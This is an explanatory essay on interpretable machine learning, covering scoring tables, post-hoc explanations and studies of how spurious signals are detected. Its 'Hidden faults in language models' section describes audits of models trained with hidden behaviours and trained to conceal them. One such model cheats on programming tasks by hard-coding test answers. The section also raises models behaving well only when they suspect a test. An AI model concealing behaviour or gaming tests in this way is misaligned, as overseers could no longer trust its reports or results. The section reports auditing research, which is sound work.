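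Rudin's argument works against explanations that imitate the whole model, but some explanations are much narrower. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of £8,000, and the model does approve her application with that debt, the statement is true even though it doesn't copy the model. Rudin separately objects to counterfactual explanations like this one because the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant, and she may find out only when she tries.

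### A scoring table for loans

Rudin would rather have a model that people can read in full. For loans, it might be the short scoring table from earlier, with an estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Income above £25,000 | 2 |
| No missed payment in the last five years | 2 |
| Debt below £5,000 | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
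|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The lender approves anyone with at least four points. Suppose the applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000, missed a payment three years ago. She gets two points, so the lender refuses her. She can also work out that in two years the missed payment will no longer count and she will have four points.

A bank manager might have written this table, but an algorithm can learn one like it from data. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, looks for the points that minimise

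(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + λ × (number of rows)

where n is the number of past borrowers and yᵢ is +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. The score sᵢ is the borrower's total points plus a constant, which is −1 in this table. The first term is large when defaulters score high or reliable borrowers score low. The second charges λ for every row, so a fact gets a row only if it improves the predictions enough.

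The points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, which makes the search hard. With ten facts, there are about 17 trillion possible combinations of points. A collaborator of Rudin's spent months trying to build a medical scoring table by hand. Recent algorithms can find the best table, or nearly the best, within minutes if there aren't too many facts.

A loan officer can see what the scoring table leaves out. If an applicant has just inherited money, the officer knows that the score ignores it and can allow for it. COMPAS, by contrast, ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

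An interpretable model can be much longer than this table and still give short reasons. A lender might have hundreds of rules for refusal, such as "a short credit history and at least one bad past debt", and turn down anyone who meets any of them. The applicant needs to see only the rule she met, which is enough on its own for the refusal. If she met two rules, though, she would still be refused after no longer meeting one of them.

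### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

In its call for proposals, DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a chart. Rudin points out that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

Rudin gives counterexamples from criminal justice, credit scoring and power grids to the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. One model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin's team also predicted failures in New York's electrical grid from records going back to the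 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these made a much larger difference.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this might happen so often. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon effect" in 2001. Rudin argues that this effect undermines Breiman's belief that accurate models generally had to be complex.

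Suppose two borrowers fill in identical forms, but one later loses her job and defaults. A model based only on the forms cannot predict which of them will default. Such noise limits the accuracy of every model, and complex models that fit the noise do worse on new applicants. Analysts therefore use simpler kinds of model, many of which turn out to be about equally good. The more good models there are, the more likely people are to understand at least one.

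Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. Image recognition has little noise of this kind, because a photograph's contents settle whether it shows a chair. Complex networks dominate image recognition and language. Rudin's simple models also include more than linear ones. For example, the risk that someone will reoffend falls with age and then levels off. A linear model can't represent that pattern, but an additive model can, because it has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values.

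Recent comparisons suggest that interpretable models often perform worse than less interpretable ones on tabular data, though a good interpretable model is usually only slightly worse. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), which concentrated on additive models, found no strict trade-off. But the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), which uses the Elo scale from chess, rates the additive model EBM at 1292 and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, at 1532. On the usual Elo scale, a 240-point gap means LightGBM would do better about 80% of the time. However, Elo ratings count wins regardless of their margin, so the difference in performance may still be small.

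*XNNTab* (2025) compares interpretable models with XGBoost, a black box, on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, came close to XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but fell far behind on another (0.358 against 0.974). The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.19, depending on the dataset. When the comparison also includes XNNTab, a neural network built for interpretability, the best interpretable model is within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and 0.064 behind on the seventh. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on which models count as interpretable.

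*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents three inspectable models that averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, compared with 82.91% for the matching black box. For each prediction, users can see how much weight every known case received. But a large network determines which cases count as similar, so users see only the last step of the calculation.

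A lender can't easily tell in advance which interpretable method to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and measurable features of the data did not reliably predict which would perform best. Methods that search for very short models also took much longer to train.

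Meanwhile, black-box models are improving. According to *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the newest large models for tabular data have a win rate of about 83% on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks. Their advantage is less clear in medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found no advantage for TabPFN, a leading model of this type, on twelve clinical tasks. Rudin's theory would predict this result if the outcomes are noisy, although established methods aren't necessarily interpretable.

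Even a small gap in accuracy can matter to a lender, since one percentage point on 10,000 applications is 100 decisions. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems easier to defend, because it would produce a measurement for each case and still allow black boxes that are clearly better. Without a requirement of this kind, companies have little reason to look for a simpler model, because they can charge for COMPAS but could hardly charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

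### Images and language models

Nobody can write a scoring table for pixels, so Rudin's colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a typical sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The user can see which comparisons decided the answer, but not how the network calculated the similarities.

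Moshkovitz and colleagues say that no interpretable design is known for large language models and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which trained Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of concepts just before its output. To label its training text, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that marks where each one occurs. The model's score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from concepts and a part that the named concepts don't cover. Users can therefore see which concepts favoured a word, and strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

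Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow as the models got larger.

This is good evidence that developers can build language models to be much easier to inspect. But the concept layer holds only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Most of the rest belong to the network that determines which concepts are present, and people can't read its calculations the way they can read a scoring table, so the model falls short of the transparency Rudin wants for loan decisions.

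### Simple models can be misread too

The loan table has a row for debt, so a refused applicant might spend two years paying hers off, but this wouldn't get her approved. The four points needed for approval require points for both income and a clean payment record, and anyone with both is approved whatever they owe. The debt row affects only the estimated chance of repaying. Readers can discover this by adding up the combinations, which they couldn't do with a black box, but many won't think to do it.

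Weights are also easy to misinterpret, since a model may give weight to a suppressor variable that is unrelated to the outcome. And when features are correlated, a small change in the data can produce a very different model with the same accuracy. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the version they find most sensible. But it also means they shouldn't treat the chosen version as the true explanation of why people default.

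Training doesn't fully solve the problem. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even professionals misunderstood and over-trusted the output of SHAP and of InterpretML, a toolkit for interpretable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found no trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Even when a model is readable, so that the correct account of a decision is available, people still have to work it out.

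### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues criticise post-hoc explanations meant to help users trust complex models, which was DARPA's main aim. They think a "deep" explanation of a large network is faithful but too complicated for users to understand, while a "superficial" one is understandable but leaves out or misstates so much that users only think they understand the model.

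They also describe the problem as a paradox. If the explanation matches the black box completely, the black box was already readable and needed no separate explanation. If it doesn't, someone must explain how the two differ, which takes a third model, then perhaps a fourth, and so on without end.

The first half of the paradox repeats Rudin's argument. The second half is weaker, because an approximation doesn't need another explanation to be useful. A developer can measure how often the predictions of LIME's simple model differ from the black box's and decide whether the approximation is accurate enough for the purpose. The dilemma shows that no short explanation can cover everything a large network does, but most users are asking a narrower question.

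Afroogh and colleagues propose instead checking whether a model works without first explaining how. They compare this with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). People have used it safely for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although scientists don't fully understand how. Patients also rarely understand their prescriptions, and rely on qualified doctors and pharmacists. Afroogh and colleagues want users to rely on AI in the same way, through experts who have verified its outputs.

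They call the approach Interactive AI and give a roadmap for it. Experts in the field would help design the training data and give feedback while the system is in use. Each field would have standard tests, a review panel and a certificate recording how the system performed under controlled conditions. Audit trails would then track the system's accuracy in different settings, and other experts could challenge the results.

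A panel might test the loan model on past applicants whose repayment records are known, report its errors separately for different groups, and certify it only for the kinds of loan covered by the test. The lender would log every later decision so auditors could compare it with the outcome.

Afroogh and colleagues argue against relying on experts to check explanations, because an expert's approval can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful. They also cite an experiment in which explanations didn't help clinicians recognise a biased model.

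Afroogh and colleagues would keep LIME, SHAP and gradient methods because they can help developers debug and improve a model, a use they call "model-centered interpretability". They object to presenting the results to users as the reasons for a decision. They also accept that a simple, readable model may be preferable where it performs adequately, so their main disagreement with Rudin is over whether black boxes that experts have verified should be used in high-stakes work.

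Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge problems with the scheme. Experts have their own biases and may disagree about values as well as facts. Reviews could delay useful systems, powerful companies could gain control of the panels, and some people would have no access to certified experts.

### Testing covers only the cases tested

Grote (2023) questions the comparison with medicine because, in his view, findings about a machine-learning model's performance do not carry over to new settings the way drug trial results do. A loan model that passed every test during a boom may fail in a recession, when applicants with the same income and debt are more likely to lose their jobs. The lender may also retrain the model every few months, and the old certificate would then describe a model no longer in use. More frequent testing would help, but the panel can't test the model under the conditions of a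 future recession.

Certification also leaves the applicant without a reason for her refusal. She can't tell from the model's accuracy of roughly 85% whether it is right about her, or whether the lender has recorded her debt correctly. European and US law would still require the lender to tell her more. The lender could do this with a scoring table, and perhaps with a faithful post-hoc explanation.

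Rudin mentions a neural network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word described the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. If the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, the word would predict pneumonia there too, and the network could pass the test by relying on it. Rudin believes that an interpretable model, or even a black box with a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem.

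## Can explanations show that a model is unreliable?

Two well-known cases support Rudin's belief that an explanation would have exposed the pneumonia network's flaw. In one, LIME showed that a model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. In the other, heatmaps showed that a model was recognising horses by a small copyright mark in the corner of the photograph.

### The wolf and the horse

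Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made the wolf model bad by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right. The model got a husky on snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students answered questions about the model, saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, and answered again:

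| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but nearly half the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, probably because both mistakes suggested it. The experiment also didn't include a sound model, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered trust in one too.

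The same paper reports a larger experiment on a model with a fault that nobody had planted. The model, which sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones, had learned to use message headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A second model, trained after the researchers had removed many of these words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who went by the test posts would choose the worse model. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, saw explanations of both models side by side and usually chose the better one. Unlike the researchers, they didn't know about the fault. Their task was still easier than a developer's usually is, because they had two models to compare.

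In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a deep network and an older type of model, called a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For some photographs, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which researchers using the collection had not noticed.

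Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older model's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly affected the deep network. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

They also wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts a model's heatmaps into groups of similar ones, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. Using it, they found a second fault that nobody had planted. The deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding they had added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue because it continued the sky. They had missed this when checking the heatmaps by hand.

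The editing was essential, because a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. Clark and colleagues used LRP with the settings from the horse study, and their heatmaps highlighted a watermark whether or not the network relied on it. The watermark got about twice the importance of an average pixel. Whether the picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, some methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, although the picture had not changed. In the horse study, at least, the deep network's heatmap did not highlight the tag in the same photograph, so LRP was not simply marking whatever stood out.

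### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

It is harder to say whether explanations can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

To recreate this situation, they trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to name dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class in each task by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty.

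They confirmed that each network had learned the signal with a spurious score:

score = P( f(x with signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the network chooses for an image x without the signal, and j is the class that had the signal in training. If the network places 1,000 untagged X-rays in age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

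They could then compare explanations of the two kinds of network:

| Measure | What it compares | Score of a good method |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The spurious network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High |
| Cause for concern | The two networks' maps of an image without the signal | Low |
| False alarm | The two networks' maps of an image with the signal | Low |

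The second measure represents the engineer's position, since someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images. For heatmaps, the scores are a standard measure of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
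|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.)

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could have found support for that suspicion. None of them marked the blur well, even in images that had it. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the weight-randomisation test, was the best at marking the tag but the worst on the other two measures for tagged X-rays.

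The false alarms are a serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' maps with the ideal map that marks only the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient maps scored 0.76 for normal networks and 0.71 for spurious ones, so they marked the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on it.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. Yet three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which on their scale means the two networks' maps looked rather different. Maps from two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might differ as much. In any case, the engineer has only one network, so can't make this comparison, and no heatmap can mark a tag on an image that doesn't have one.

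The researchers also tested TCAV, which detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied these as concepts, but did not detect the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, TCAV gave similar results for the spurious and normal networks. A user would therefore have to think of the hospital tag before TCAV could find it. A related method, ACE, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

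The last method ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, the spurious network's most influential images included more tagged ones than a normal network's did, which is a useful clue for someone who chooses a tagged X-ray to inspect. But its most influential images also included more from the correct class. People often take this as a sign of a good explanation, so the spurious network could look better than the normal one.

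### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a random half of the participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the network's predictions. The median ratings were:

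| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not reject the spurious network, whichever explanation method they saw. With a warning, they rejected it only when they saw TCAV scores. Even without a warning, though, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the spurious network's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. This moved people from recommending a bad model to being undecided, which might prompt a careful developer to investigate but would not stop someone in a hurry from using the model.

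The wolf experiment probably went better because the students had studied machine learning, the snow was easy to see, and the model's mistakes had already drawn attention to it. A later user study, *When more precision is worse* (2026), found that participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation showed an AI system using the background of a scene. So people may overlook a fault even when an explanation shows it.

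Adebayo and colleagues tested only images. A loan model may be easier to check, because its inputs are named columns. If the model uses the bank branch, a full list of SHAP values will include the branch even if nobody suspected it. The developer would still have to recognise that the branch is a spurious signal rather than a suppressor variable that makes the model more accurate.

### Replacing the human reader with a classifier

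Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain information about a spurious signal that people can't see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious network.

For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 30 of each kind, with new images. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It did better than that with every method:

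| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Some of the 3D images did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class that the signal had marked in training. People could see nothing unusual in the heatmaps for these images, but the classifier identified the spurious networks at least 98% of the time.

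Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. They invented an ideal heatmap method and another that produced pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure gave the two almost the same score, 0.991 and 0.996, while Cardozo and colleagues' own measure gave them 0.82 and 0.51. They add that the earlier measures use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training images, so their scores aren't comparable across types of explanation.

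The two studies are compatible because one mainly tested people and the other tested a trained classifier. Adebayo and colleagues mostly measured whether explanations looked different and whether people noticed a problem, whereas the classifier was trained on correctly labelled explanations from 140 networks, including 70 with the signal it had to detect. The engineer with the knee X-rays has one network and no labelled examples. To train such a classifier, she would have to know which signal to plant, and if she knew that, she could test her network directly by pasting the signal onto some X-rays and seeing whether the diagnosis changed. The classifier may also have picked up a side effect of training on altered images that had little to do with how much the networks relied on the signal.

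### Newer searches for spurious signals

Adebayo and colleagues had found that TCAV raised few false alarms, but a more recent test shows that this depends on the images used for the check. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions on images without a certain microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then checked it on sets of images in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The concept vectors behind TCAV still gave the artefact considerable importance. So did linear probes, simple models that try to predict a concept from a network's activations, and their scores rose as the correlation got stronger. Both methods test whether a concept can be read from the activations, and a concept correlated with melanoma often can be, even if the network does not use it.

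Their own method, ICON, considers all the supplied concepts and the correct answer together, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. It gave the unused artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. For networks that had trained on the artefact, it gave the artefact as much as 43% of the importance in the final output.

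ICON also found a fault that nobody had planted. A network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed the network's predictions mainly to the person's sex. Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a smaller set of people in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to guessing. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

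However, sex was on the list of 30 concepts the researchers supplied, and ICON can't identify a concept that is missing from the list. It does measure how much variation the list leaves unexplained, which was about 22% for the output of another network that estimated people's age from brain scans. The unexplained variation might come from a missing concept or from a listed concept that the network represents in a more complicated way, and ICON can't distinguish between the two.

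Other recent methods try to work without a list. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) extracts concepts from an image network automatically and examines how each concept's activation would change if the network corrected its mistakes. A spurious concept should become more active when the network corrects a missed case and less active when it corrects a false detection. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for evidence in the training images. Its researchers added a patch to training pictures of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Heatmaps of the training images showed the patch, which a heatmap of the misclassified picture couldn't do because that picture had no patch.

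*UNMASK* (2026), a method for models that classify text, checks suspected cues against the model's behaviour. For example, if the model may treat the word "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive film review, the method tests whether the model labels negative reviews that mention Spielberg as positive more often than reviews without the name. If a cue passes this test, the method then tests it again by editing the text. The horse study followed the same order, using the heatmap to find a suspected cue and edited pictures to confirm it.

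### Hidden faults in language models

Language models can have faults that are much harder to describe than a tag in a picture, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Researchers look for these faults partly with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features and give each one a short label. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often find nothing on out-of-distribution data.

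In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They also trained each model not to disclose its behaviour. An AI investigator, which did not know the behaviour, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. When the investigator could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

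Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The best results, between 51.6% and 58.0% across all the models, came from tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model under investigation.

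Sometimes the investigator had the internal evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, so a stronger one might have used this evidence.

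False alarms are common with language models too, including when the auditor only asks questions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from a model and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. When the answers came from direct questions to a Llama model with no planted quirk, the auditor correctly reported no quirk in only 8% of trials. It usually reported a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged. With two other ways of prompting the model, it was right about half the time.

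Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had trained into the models. For example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, read a short function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and the model usually described the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

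They then gave another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, they also gave it one of three tools for reading the studied model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after a stronger Claude model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

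Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find than the causes of natural errors because they often show up in the activations as topics that appear nowhere in the conversation. An investigator can therefore look for whatever seems out of place, whereas the cause of a natural error is usually something in the prompt, such as the word "max". The tools detected both the word and the mistake, but their output almost never said that one caused the other. One of the tools that uses ordinary language produced such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

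The predictor could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. So these results don't rule out methods that switch off parts of a model to see what happens. Renaming the inputs is enough to settle the "max" and "min" error, so nobody would need an internal tool for it. Developers most want such tools for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on cases that can be checked as a bad sign for these questions.

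## Are models with better explanations more reliable?

A developer who has looked for faults in a model and found none may still take sensible explanations as a sign that the model is reliable. If two loan models are equally accurate on past applicants but one has better explanations, the developer would naturally expect that one to be more accurate in a recession.

The expectation that models with better explanations are more reliable could mean several things. A good explanation might be a sign that a particular output is correct. Good explanations across many cases might be a sign that the model will do well on new data. Or training a model to have better explanations might make it more reliable. Each of these could be true without the others.

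A bad model can also have faithful explanations. Most researchers who have tested whether models with better explanations are more reliable measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, usually as the overlap between the features an explanation highlights and the features people consider relevant.

### Training a model to be right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed correcting a model through its explanations. People mark features that should not affect the answer, and training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them. The training process minimises

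−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual training error, where yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right answer for the nth example and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k. In the second term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j as irrelevant for the nth example, and 0 if not. The rest of the bracket is a gradient, so the term is large when a small change to a marked feature would change the model's probabilities a lot. The last term keeps the model's weights θ small.

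Take a loan model with two inputs, income and branch, each coded as +1 or −1. In the training data the two always match, and +1 goes with repayment. The model turns a score s into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Three possible models fit the data equally well:

| Score s | Training error per applicant | Penalty if people mark the branch as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × branch | 0.13 | 2.32 |
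| income + branch | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 2 × income | 0.13 | 0 |

The training error gives no reason to prefer any of these models. With a large enough λ₁, the penalty favours the one that uses only income, which will keep working if branch and income are no longer linked.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the penalty covered the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on normal digits. In another experiment, they added irrelevant flower measurements to breast cancer data. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed these measurements from the test data, but a network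 trained with the penalty did almost equally well with and without them.

Developers can't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, as they usually would, because those data normally contain the same misleading signal. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If nobody knows which features are irrelevant, they suggest training one model, then training another that is penalised for relying on the same features. An expert can then choose between models that work for different reasons. In the digit experiment, the second model already ignored the squares.

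These are good results, but the researchers had planted the misleading signals and could mark them exactly. Marking features is harder in practice. For example, people might mark a suppressor variable as irrelevant, and penalising it would make the model worse.

### Random annotations worked just as well

The next test was on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often ignore the picture and guess from the wording of the question. Models that do this score poorly on the VQA-CPv2 dataset, because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to be most sensitive to the parts of the picture that people found relevant, and both had raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

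Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong annotations. The model without any such training scored 40.1%. The others scored as follows:

| Regions the training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Regions people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions people found irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
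| Random regions that changed during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. So the models had improved, but not because they had learned where to look.

Shrestha and colleagues think the extra training worked by disrupting what the model had memorised about the questions. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a dataset whose common answers stayed the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers then tried a method that used no annotations and penalised the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. It reached 48.9% accuracy when applied to just 1% of the training data.

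The human annotations improved the explanations somewhat. Models trained on them were more likely than the others to rely on a relevant region when they answered correctly, but they did so in only 30% of correct answers for HINT and 20% for SCR. Accuracy also improved, but the better explanations did not cause the improvement.

One objection is that the data made success nearly impossible. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) points out that these models receive only a list of objects that another program has detected in the picture, not the picture itself. If that program misses the relevant object, training can't teach the model to use it. The paper argues that many training and test questions had this problem, which would hide the benefit of good annotations.

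### VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, looked for a method that would pass the random-annotation test. Theirs, called VisFIS, adds four objectives to ordinary training:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly when it sees only the regions people marked as important.
- **Uncertainty:** when it sees only the unimportant regions, it should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
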